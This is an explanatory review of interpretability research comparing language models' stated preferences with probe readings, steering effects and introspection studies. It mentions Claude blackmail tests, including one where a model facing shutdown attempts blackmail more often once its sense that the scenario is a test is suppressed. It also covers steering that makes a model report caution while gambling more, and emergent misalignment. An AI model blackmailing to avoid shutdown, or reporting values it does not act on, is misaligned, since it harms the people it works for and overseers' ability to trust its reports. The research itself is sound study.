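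The steering results matter more than the decoding results. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure for finding emotion directions and compared the results with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. The static vectors reproduced much of the decoding evidence. The story writer had been forbidden to name the emotion, but a story about a desperate man still contains many words that often appear near "desperate". Steering can also mislead, however. If steering with "hostile" makes the model interpret helping someone as a hostile act, its rating of helping will fall even though its preferences are the same. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered with a vector half the residual stream's average length, about eight times the maximum in Gilg and colleagues' main experiment.

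### One axis for good, true and agreeable?

All these directions run from something bad to something good, so they could be the same axis under different names. The preference vector gives some support to this idea, because it also separates true statements from false ones. When Gilg and colleagues had models say true and false statements, the probe's average scores for the two groups were 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, although the researchers had trained the probe only on choices between tasks. The emotion vectors also fit, since according to Williams, the main dimension along which they differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

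However, we would also expect the truth result from a preference vector, because developers train assistants to be honest, so an assistant would rather make true statements. When Gemma was prompted to be a compulsive liar, the difference reversed, from +1.9 to −1.84. We would expect this reversal if the direction represents what the current character would want to say, or would agree with, but not if it represents truth itself, because the statements were as true as before.

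The correlations that Lu and colleagues report are less decisive than they look, because two axes can give similar scores without pointing the same way. The researchers compared their axis with one derived from true and false claims about the alphabet, and the claims' scores on the two axes correlated at 0.995. But if the activations for a set of claims varied ten times as much between true and false as in any other direction, an axis with a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to the true-false direction would still give scores that correlated at 0.95 with scores along that direction. Williams describes a maze experiment by Han and colleagues in which the direction between rewarded and penalised outcomes had a cosine similarity of just 0.12 with the main emotion dimension, although reward did fall on the pleasant side.

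The valence-assent axis might also only favour positive words in the answer, such as "support", "correct" or "positive". This would explain why it had no effect on "apple" and "banana". But favouring positive words can't explain Gilg and colleagues' steering result. "Task A" is no more positive than "Task B", and the effect followed the steered task in both orders, so steering must have changed something attached to the task itself.

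A single axis of goodness also doesn't explain some of the details well. The preference probes carried over the tastes of whichever character supplied the training data, which a single axis wouldn't do. And when Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude would resort to blackmail, adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less likely, so blackmail doesn't simply follow the pleasant-unpleasant dimension.

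The preference vector, the valence-assent axis and the emotion vectors probably share a general component for "favourable", and each probably also contains information specific to its labels. A shared component wouldn't count against the preference vector, because a model choosing between a poem and a maths problem needs some common scale to compare them. But the directions come from three different models, so researchers can't measure the angles between them. Researchers would need to find all three in one model, remove the shared component from the preference vector, and test whether what remains still changes which task the model picks.

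## Does what a model reports match what its activations show?

A probe can predict which task a model will choose, but its output is harder to compare with what the model reports because the two have no common unit. Suppose a model rates a statement 5 on a six-point scale, and a probe applied to the same prompt gives 2.3. The size of the probe's output depends on how the researcher fitted its weights. Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten would change 2.3 to 23 without changing how the probe classifies any text. So a researcher can't tell from these two numbers whether the model reports more or less than it represents.

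A correlation can show that a model's ratings rise and fall with the probe's scores, but the two would correlate even if every rating were two points too high. To find out whether the model exaggerates or underreports, researchers have to put the ratings and the scores on the same scale.

### Reading preferences that a model declines to state

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, avoided ratings altogether by comparing pairs. They studied 13 models of the time, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Asked which of two ethnic groups is "more positive", assistants such as Llama 2 declined to answer, and the researchers wanted to know whether the activations contained a preference anyway. Their probe gives each word a score and turns the scores for words a and b into a probability:

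P(a over b) = exp(θ · h_a) / [exp(θ · h_a) + exp(θ · h_b)]

Here h_a is the activation vector for word a, and θ is the list of learned weights. The probe was trained on harmless pairs, such as "happy" and "sad", helping and stealing, or a larger and a smaller number. It was then applied to countries, religions, political ideologies, and men and women in the same jobs. In Mistral 7B, European countries scored higher than African ones in 65.6% of the comparisons, and left-wing ideologies scored higher than right-wing ones in 59.6%.

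Tang and colleagues conclude that assistant training doesn't remove bias from a model's representations. That seems right if bias means an association between certain words and positive ones. But such associations can come directly from the training text, so they needn't be preferences. In GPT-J, an older model, left-wing ideologies won 71.3% of the comparisons, but only 44.7% in a version further trained on posts from a far-right forum. The win rates also can't show how far a report departs from the activations, because declining to answer isn't a rating they can be compared with.

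### Putting a rating and a probe on one scale

Wu and Shi (2026) built a common scale in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They studied the motives a model attributes to another person, so their work can show how a report might exceed what the model represents internally, but it doesn't measure the model's own values.

In Wu and Shi's story, a physician called Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for services that nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells no one or informs the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The model rates 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives, three each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. When he reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did on the six-point scale, and his self-interest about one point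 lower. It also rated his intent to harm lower than people did. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5, showed broadly the same pattern, although Wu and Shi couldn't examine their activations.

The model may have given low ratings for malice because it represents little of it, or it may represent malice but not report it, perhaps because its training discouraged such accusations. Similarly, the high ratings for virtue may match what the model represents, or they may overstate it.

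To separate these explanations, Wu and Shi took two measurements at the token where Gemma was about to answer. The first was the rating, calculated as the average of the digits 1 to 6 weighted by their probabilities. The second was the score of a linear probe for the motive in the statement.

The probes were trained on 70 everyday events, each written with four different motives. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog. Depending on the version, he does so because the lease forbids pets, because the dog is alone all day, because he hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or because he wants to get the tenant into trouble. The rest of the text stays the same, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the action.

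These texts also supply the scale. For each motive, Wu and Shi converted both readings with the same formula:

index = (reading − mean for the opposite motive) / (mean for the motive − mean for the opposite motive)

The reported ratings and the probe scores are each rescaled so that the average for texts stating the motive becomes 1 and the average for texts stating its opposite becomes 0. Intent to harm was treated as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. In an invented example, texts stating duty have an average rating of 5.5 and texts stating its opposite have an average of 3.0, so a rating of 5.75 becomes 1.1. If the probe averages 4 on the first set and −6 on the second, a probe score of 1 becomes 0.7, and the report exceeds the internal reading by 0.4.

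### Too much virtue, too little malice

Wu and Shi preregistered the hypotheses and decision rule for the main test before the final run. The test covers the versions in which Dr Bauer goes to the compliance office or the authorities. The intervals come from repeating the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of the 70 events.

| Motive | Dr Bauer tells | Probe | Rating | Rating minus probe | 95% interval |
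|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Compliance office | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 | 0.28 to 0.70 |
| Duty | Authorities | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Concern for others | Compliance office | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 | 0.58 to 0.97 |
| Concern for others | Authorities | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| Self-interest | Compliance office | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
| Self-interest | Authorities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.20 to 0.15 |
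| Intent to harm | Compliance office | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.12 to 0.06 |
| Intent to harm | Authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.15 to 0.06 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the intervals include zero, and Wu and Shi conclude that the model isn't suppressing malice. For duty and concern for others, the rating is clearly higher than the internal reading, so they conclude that the model reports more virtue than it represents.

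The result for intent to harm is less certain than the one for self-interest. Its estimates lie at the very bottom of their intervals, so nearly every resample gave a higher value than the full set of texts did. Resampling seems to push the difference upwards, and an interval that corrected for this might exclude zero, though any suppression would still be small.

Wu and Shi's free-text experiment is better evidence that the model isn't just avoiding any mention of malice, because it readily attributed malice once the story contained a reason for it. In an earlier study, 201 people explained in their own words why an employee had reported misleading advice or kept quiet about it. Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma did so in at most 1% of its completions. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised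 Gemma's rate to between 55% and 93%, while adding an irrelevant sentence about an armchair left it at 7% or less.

The final run used 200 new simulated respondents for each version of the story, and its results matched the pilot's to within 0.02. This is a weak replication because the story, the model and the 70 events were the same, and the respondents differed only in details such as age and gender, which hardly affect the readings.

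### How anchors and probes can create a gap

A low internal reading means little if the probe can't detect the motive. To test this, Wu and Shi added a sentence that states the motive outright, for example that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. Both readings should then be close to 1. The table gives the range of each reading across versions of the story, excluding the silent version for duty.

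| Motive stated in the story | Probe | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.84 to 0.92 | 1.41 to 1.44 |
| Self-interest | 0.57 to 0.68 | 1.13 to 1.30 |
| Intent to harm | 0.90 to 1.01 | 0.52 to 1.02 |

The probes do detect these motives. But the rating for duty exceeds the probe reading by about half a unit even when the story says that Dr Bauer acted out of duty, which is roughly the same gap as in the original story. This is likely because the texts marking 1 on the scale concern small matters, such as a dog in a rented flat, and a model may reasonably see a stronger moral obligation in reporting medical fraud. If the whistleblowing story that states duty marked 1 instead, the gap would shrink from 0.5 or 0.6 to less than 0.2. Wu and Shi planned to use versions of the story as anchors in their first preregistration, which covered only intent to harm, but later switched to the everyday texts.

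They did test two other anchors for zero, the bottom of the scale. The results for duty and concern were the same, and the difference for intent to harm stayed between −0.08 and −0.20. But every version kept the same texts at 1, so these tests couldn't reveal a problem at the top of the scale, where the duty ratings lie.

The gap for concern would remain if the upper anchor changed. In the compliance-office version, the probe reads 0.05 in the original story and at least 0.67 when the story states the motive, while the rating is already 0.79 without the statement. To test whether the probe can detect concern that the story only implies, Wu and Shi added sentences that hint at a motive without naming it and compared how far each reading moved.

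- A grudge against Dr Schmitt raised the reading for intent to harm by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.
- Patients of Dr Bauer's own who were at risk raised the reading for concern by 0.13 and the rating by 0.27.
- Competition with Dr Schmitt for a position raised the reading for self-interest by only 0.03, but the rating by 0.50.

The probe for intent to harm detects an implied motive about as well as the rating does. The probe for self-interest hardly responds, so it may be missing something the model infers and uses. The probe for concern falls in between, and its weak response to implied motives could explain part of the apparent exaggeration. Wu and Shi acknowledge that a reading near zero shows only that there is no linear signal along the probed direction.

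A probe's statistical properties can also create a gap between what a model reports and what its activations show. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave models a student's answers to one questionnaire and had them answer six others as that student. They did this for 272 Taiwanese students and calculated how strongly traits such as empathy and loneliness correlated, once from the models' answers and once from answers that a probe predicted from the activations. All later steps were identical. They compared both sets of correlations with those in the students' real answers, using a slope that is above 1 when the model exaggerates the correlations.

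Across nine models, the slopes were 1.38 to 1.77 for the probes and 0.52 to 1.53 for the answers. This could mean that the models represented stronger links between traits than they reported, but the probing method alone inflated the slopes when Hsu and colleagues ran it on synthetic data, probably because predicted answers leave out much of the noise in real ones and so correlate more strongly. In Llama 3 8B, assigning the activations to the wrong students still gave a slope of 0.25, compared with 1.70 for the correct ones. The activations clearly contain information about individual students, but the size of the gap between the probe and answer slopes depends partly on the method.

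### Shifting the ratings to the human level

Wu and Shi also steered Gemma at layer 33 of 48, using the difference in mean activations between texts that state a motive and texts that state its opposite. They steered only at the token where the model was about to answer. A strength of 1 adds the whole difference.

Steering towards intent to harm or self-interest raised the rating for that motive to the human average at a strength of about 0.9. Steering away from concern for others lowered its rating to the human average at only 0.27. The rating for duty barely moved until 0.8, then fell steeply and reached the human average at 0.9, by which point the rating for concern was 0.81 points too low. Steering towards either malevolent motive also raised the ratings for the other and for concern, so no single shift reproduced the human profile.

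Wu and Shi think this supports their account, in which weak malice comes from the representation and excess virtue from the report. The result for duty fits, but the result for concern doesn't fit well, because concern had the largest gap between rating and probe yet responded to the smallest shift. Duty may have needed a stronger push simply because its rating was close to the top of the scale.

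Random directions of the same length made the model stop producing digits, so the effect depended on the direction. But steering along the probe's own weights barely changed the ratings at moderate strengths and broke the output at high ones. The steering therefore shows that differences between the motive texts can affect the ratings, not that the model uses the direction Wu and Shi took their internal readings from.

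### What the question itself changes

Wu and Shi took both of their readings after the model had read the question. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether this timing matters when a model rates itself. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight assistant models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, without assuming that the models have feelings. For each state, they computed a direction from contrasting responses, such as those written under instructions to be happy and to be sad.

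Each model then had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was, and removed the question and answer before continuing. They compared changes in the ratings with changes in the probe's scores, so the two didn't need a common scale. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe's score rises by one standard deviation, averaged over the models.

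| Where the researchers read the probe | Association with the rating, across the four states |
|---|---|
| Over the response before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| At the start of the answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| At the start of the next response, with no question asked | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The model's ratings track the probe's scores mainly when those scores are taken after the question. Over the ten turns, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the scores taken before the question fell. Among the cases with a significant positive association, scores taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, compared with only 2.0% for scores taken before it.

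Asking the question also moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary response. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that a question can change the state it is meant to measure. However, a question about the length of the last response, which mentions no internal state, moved the scores just as far. The shift may therefore come more from the switch from conversation to producing a single digit than from any change in something like happiness. In either case, a probe reading taken after the question is a poor substitute for one taken before it.

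A match between report and probe would not by itself establish introspection. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a report is introspective only if the internal state it describes helps cause it. The ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study partly meet this condition, since steering moved them in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. A model's rating of its own state also correlated with its rating of the user's state almost as strongly as with its rating of how "the assistant" seemed. Larger models' ratings were not more closely tied to the state probed before the question, or to the probe for the right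 state.

Martorell and Bianchi caution that a probe at the start of the answer may partly read the rating that the model is about to give. In Wu and Shi's study, this could hide a gap between the model's ratings and what it represented earlier. Wu and Shi trained each probe at the answer position, on prompts that asked about the same motive, so texts that stated the motive were also the ones about to receive a high rating. A probe could succeed partly by detecting that a high rating was coming. It can't be doing only that, because the internal readings for concern differ too much from the ratings. But if the model represented malice while reading the story and stopped before answering, the probe reading and the rating could both be low, and Wu and Shi would not detect the suppression.

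The gap between a model's report and a probe's reading can vary with the set-up, even when there is a right answer and both are measured in the same unit. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of OLMo 3 32B over one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. When they made the change at the first layer, a probe identified the sentence 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. When they made an equally strong change six layers later, the model was right only 37.7% of the time. Testing only the later layer could have suggested that the model was generally unable to report such changes.

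## Do a model's reports and its choices come from the same internal state?

In the invented bonus example, the model endorses equal treatment on a questionnaire and then divides the money $700 and $300. This mismatch could have several causes inside the network. The model may compute its questionnaire answer and its choice from different representations, so that the one behind the answer doesn't affect the choice. It may use a single representation of how much equality matters, which later layers turn into a rating in one context and a decision in another. Or the mismatch may be an artefact of context, because the survey and the bonus task put the network into such different states that no one has yet made a fair comparison between the answer and the choice.

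Comparing a model's reports with its choices can't show whether they come from the same internal state. Researchers can learn more by making the same change to the model's activations when it reports a preference and when it makes a choice, then checking whether both change together.

### The same push during a questionnaire and a gamble

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered risk-taking in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B), using the same layers and matched steering strength for questionnaires and gambling tasks.

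In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards. Most earn points, but a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The prompt gives the number of loss cards and the size of the gains and losses, and the model has to state in advance how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is gone. Again the model states a number in advance. For both tasks, the researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers and calculated

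risk score = log [P(more than half the maximum) / P(half or fewer)]

One questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely respondents are to do 30 risky things, including gambling. The other, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 items, none of which mention risk. The researchers combined its scores into a profile that earlier work had linked to risk-taking in people: high extraversion and openness, and low neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

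The study used nine methods to build steering directions. Two used instructions for the task, such as "Take maximum risks" against "Be extremely cautious". Two used no descriptions and instead compared activations on card boards or balloons where the model itself would go far with those where it would stop early. The other five described a person, three as someone who takes risks and two through a broad personality profile.

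The table counts combinations of a method, a model and a task or questionnaire. An effect is the difference between the score with the vector added and the score with it subtracted, measured in units of the typical spread that random directions produced. The researchers counted an effect as clear if it went the expected way and was more than 3.5 units from the random directions' average.

| Source of the direction | Clear effects on behaviour | Median effect on behaviour | Clear effects on self-report | Median effect on self-report |
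|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 0.7 (risk), 0.4 (personality) | 31 of 40 | 6.6 (risk), 8.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 (DOSPERT), 6.9 (Big Five) |

Steering a model to describe itself as a risk-taker didn't make it gamble more, even at eight times the main steering strength. The methods ranked in a similar order when the researchers put the descriptions and instructions into prompts, so the pattern isn't specific to steering.

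The figure of 42.1 looks so large partly because random directions hardly affect these tasks. In one version, the own-choice direction shifted the risk score on the card task by 0.85, about enough to raise the chance of turning over more than half the deck from 40% to 60%.

### Why task instructions only seem to affect both

The instruction for the card task also tells the model to flip as many cards as possible, so a steering vector built from it could encode "pick a large number" as well as "take risks". To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues computed 12 directions for such shortcuts, covering quantities, task wording, answer formats and agreement with the questionnaire items. They then subtracted from each steering vector its components along these directions.

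After the researchers removed the shortcuts, the task-instruction vectors kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-reports but only 32% of their effect on behaviour. This remaining effect on behaviour did not clearly exceed that of random directions at any strength. The own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on behaviour. So no method reliably changed both self-reports and behaviour.

The 32% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers note that any shortcut they missed would make it too high. But players in these tasks also take more risk by picking larger numbers, so removing quantities may have removed part of what the instruction was supposed to convey, which would make the figure too low.

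### Making reports and choices agree or conflict

Directions that affected the same output were similar, while directions that affected different outputs were nearly perpendicular. After the researchers removed everything the behaviour vectors shared with the families of vectors that change self-reports, the task-instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and the own-choice vectors kept 92%.

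If two directions are nearly perpendicular, a researcher can combine them and set each push separately. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed a behaviour direction B, taken from the model's own choices, with a self-report direction S, taken from trait descriptions:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS, rescaled to length 1

Here β sets the share of the self-report direction, and s is +1 or −1. Suppose B and S lie along two perpendicular axes and β is 0.5. Before rescaling, the mixture is (0.5, 0.5) if s is +1 and (0.5, −0.5) if s is −1. Both mixtures push behaviour the same way but push self-reports in opposite directions.

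With s at +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s at −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77.4% of cases (69% to 89% across the four models), up from 8.5%. A model could therefore report more caution while taking larger gambles.

This shows that someone with access to the activations can create such conflicts, but not how often they arise on their own. The researchers had selected directions that strongly affected one output and barely affected the other, and they scored whether each output moved the intended way, not how far. In Ministral, the conflicting mixtures reached their target 29 percentage points less often than the agreeing ones, though in Qwen there was no difference. Conflict was harder to produce when the behaviour direction also moved self-reports slightly the same way, so the two outputs are weakly connected.

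### What the gambling results can't settle

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the gap lies in the model's representations. Their results make it unlikely that the gap is only an artefact of context, since the same vector changed the questionnaire answers but not the choices in the card game. But the questionnaire and the card game are still different contexts, even when the same vector is added in both. The model could have a single representation of risk-taking that affects its survey answers but not how many cards it picks. The experiment is stronger evidence that the trait directions don't control gambling than that each output has its own risk disposition.

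A simpler interpretation is that the own-choice directions represent "this board is favourable" instead of "risk is attractive". A sensible player turns over more cards when a board has few loss cards or large gains, so the boards on which a model turns over many cards are likely to be the better ones, and the difference in activations may reflect that. Steering with it would then make any board look better. The model would turn over more cards without any change in its attitude to risk, so its answers about skydiving need not change.

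The transfer results fit this interpretation. An own-choice direction built on one task and applied to the other had only 7% of the effect of a direction built for the second task. A general taste for risk should carry over from the card task to the balloon task much better than that. The balloon results are less reliable, because the models put only about 4% of their probability on the answers the researchers scored, compared with 98% in the card task.

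Risk-taking is also only one disposition, and it is hard to measure consistently, even in people. In a large study by Frey and colleagues, which Kocielnik and colleagues cite, different risk questionnaires gave similar results, but behavioural tasks correlated weakly with each other and with the questionnaires. A gap between reported and actual risk-taking may not extend to values such as honesty or fairness.

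### Training in a preference and asking about it

Other researchers have found that a model can describe what drives its choices. In their main experiments, they train a known preference into the model using only examples of choices, then ask the model to describe it, so that they can check its report against the preference they trained.

Betley and colleagues introduced the design in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of behaviour such as risk-seeking, and the models could then report the new tendency although nothing in the prompt hinted at it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended this from broad tendencies to numbers. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. The options differed on five attributes, and each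 character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character picked the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Suppose, for illustration, that Macbeth considers only two attributes, with weights of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. A flat that rates 0.9 and 0.5 on them scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one that rates 0.4 and 0.2 scores 32 − 8 = 24, so he chooses the flat with the higher ceiling. The models were given 50 such choices per character, but not the weights.

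The researchers then estimated the weights behind each trained model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. Next, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, as well as on 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and those estimated from their choices.

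| Reports compared with choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after training on reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

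Because the weights were random, this is strong evidence in the case of the trained preferences. A model can't guess from common sense that Macbeth dislikes large flats, and it couldn't look back at its choices, because they were in other conversations. But with a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, or about 55% after the extra training. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

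The untrained preferences are weaker evidence, because common sense may help a model report them. A model can predict what Jean Valjean would look for in a breakfast cereal without using anything that drives its own choice. Training on reports could also have taught the models to use the −100 to 100 scale better.

Even for the trained preferences, an accurate report doesn't show that the report and the choice come from the same state. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. They acknowledge that training the models on choices may also have taught them to give the matching description. They raise a similar possibility for Betley and colleagues' models, which may have learned to call themselves risk-seeking while learning to take risks. In both cases, the same training could have changed two separate parts of the network.

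Plunkett and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own answers predicted those answers better than other models could. But a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then describing it, which would reveal nothing about why it gives that answer.

### Reporting a concept that a researcher inserted

A direct test is to change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes to match. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models, of which Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the most capable. He computed a vector for a word such as "poetry" by recording the activations just before the model's answer to "Tell me about poetry" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject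 a "thought" into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. This excludes cases where the model writes "poetry" first and then infers the injection from its own output. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one.

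Lindsey also tested whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer yes, but they didn't raise the rate of yes answers to unrelated questions. The model might also be claiming a detection just to get a chance to talk about poetry, so he let it name any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

Like Comsa and Shanahan, he counts a report as introspective only if the state it describes helps cause it. He also requires that the report be accurate, that the state's influence not pass through the model's earlier output, and that the model represent that it is in this state instead of just turning the state into words. He acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence for the last condition, but they support the others in the successful trials.

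One experiment tested something closer to a report about a choice: a model's account of whether it meant to write a word. Lindsey inserted "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore depends partly on its earlier internal states. But Lindsey had written the word both times, so the second report was false even though it depended on an internal state.

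Lindsey stresses that failures are the norm and that such injections never occur in ordinary use. The wording of the question also mattered, since just 2 of 50 trials suggested that the model had recognised the concept when he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. His method tests whether a model can name what is active, but an accurate report about values must also describe how that content affects a choice.

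Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection to a related technique in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into an English description and then tries to rebuild the activation from that description. They argue that a description can contain enough information to identify the activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

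### The part of the network that supplies the words

Research on a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests why some internal states are easier to report than others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that dispose the model to say a particular word, now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream h would change the final layer at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

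J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by W, the matrix that turns the final layer into word scores, gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call the combinations of a few of these directions the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

They then tested whether this small part supplies the model's reports. They had the model think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the vector for each concept into its J-space part, which accounts for 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping one sport's J-space part for another's put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

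A model can therefore represent and use information that it cannot report. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the original paper. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it continued the text in Spanish. The swap changed the model's report but not its practised behaviour, much as the trait directions changed questionnaire answers but not gambling behaviour.

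The J-space also affects some choices. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that would let it blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model reasoned that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. What the model was disposed to say about its situation had evidently influenced its actions.

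They also trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new ethical concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. Betley and colleagues had found that training a model's behaviour changes how it describes itself, and this experiment shows that training what a model says can also change how it behaves.

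Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core claims on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But he expects the method to miss important concepts and flag irrelevant ones, partly because it looks only for concepts that match a single token. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single stream, since several independent mechanisms could make different representations available. If so, accurate reports about one kind of decision would give little reason to trust reports about another.

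Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently automatic or practised behaviour may bypass the J-space. This matters for values because an assistant makes many value-laden choices, such as what to leave out of its advice, without being asked to deliberate.

### When a report is informative

The two bodies of evidence conflict most plainly on risk-taking. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to take risks describe themselves as risk-seeking, while Kocielnik and colleagues found that steering models towards riskier gambles barely changes their self-descriptions. But the two methods test different things. Because training adjusts many weights over many examples, it can change choices and reports together even if neither depends on the other. Steering adds one vector for the length of one prompt, so it reveals only connections that already exist. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that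 training may also strengthen a weak existing connection.

The questions also differ in how closely they match the choices. Plunkett and colleagues asked about the same character, kind of decision and attributes that the model had used in its choices. The DOSPERT questions are mostly about activities unrelated to cards or balloons. A close match is not enough, since Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their own behaviour poorly even when they saw the exact test questions. The better results came after training that had either instilled the preference or rewarded accurate reports.

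The kind of preference probably matters as well. "Ceiling height counts for a lot" is easy to put into words, and a model can apply it as a rule. A tendency that emerges from many small adjustments, such as going slightly further on favourable card boards, may never take a form the model can report. This would fit the J-space results, but those results involve concepts such as sports and languages, and none of these studies tested whether a preference that drives choices lies inside or outside the J-space.

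A model's report of a preference is most trustworthy when the preference is narrow and easy to name, the question matches the decision, and someone has checked similar reports from that model against its choices. Even then, the report may become inaccurate if something changes the model's choices but not its reports. Plunkett and colleagues could not steer their models to test for this because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights.

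## Do the values belong to the model or to the character it plays?

A model's reports can only contradict its choices if both come from the same agent, and with a language model they may not. The same weights can produce a helpful assistant and, with a different prompt, a character like Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. Each character has its own questionnaire answers, choices and probe readings. If a researcher surveys the assistant and then observes Kross's choices, the results will conflict because the two characters differ, which doesn't show that either one's reports contradict its own choices.

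Training can also change the character unintentionally. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. In one of their examples, a model learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and then named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner.

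### Who could hold the values?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a network learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, because predicting what someone in a story does next requires modeling what that person wants. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They consider it questionable to attribute values to the network itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel.

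Emergent misalignment fits this account. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, nearly the same examples don't make the model broadly misaligned, presumably because following a request isn't a sign of malice.

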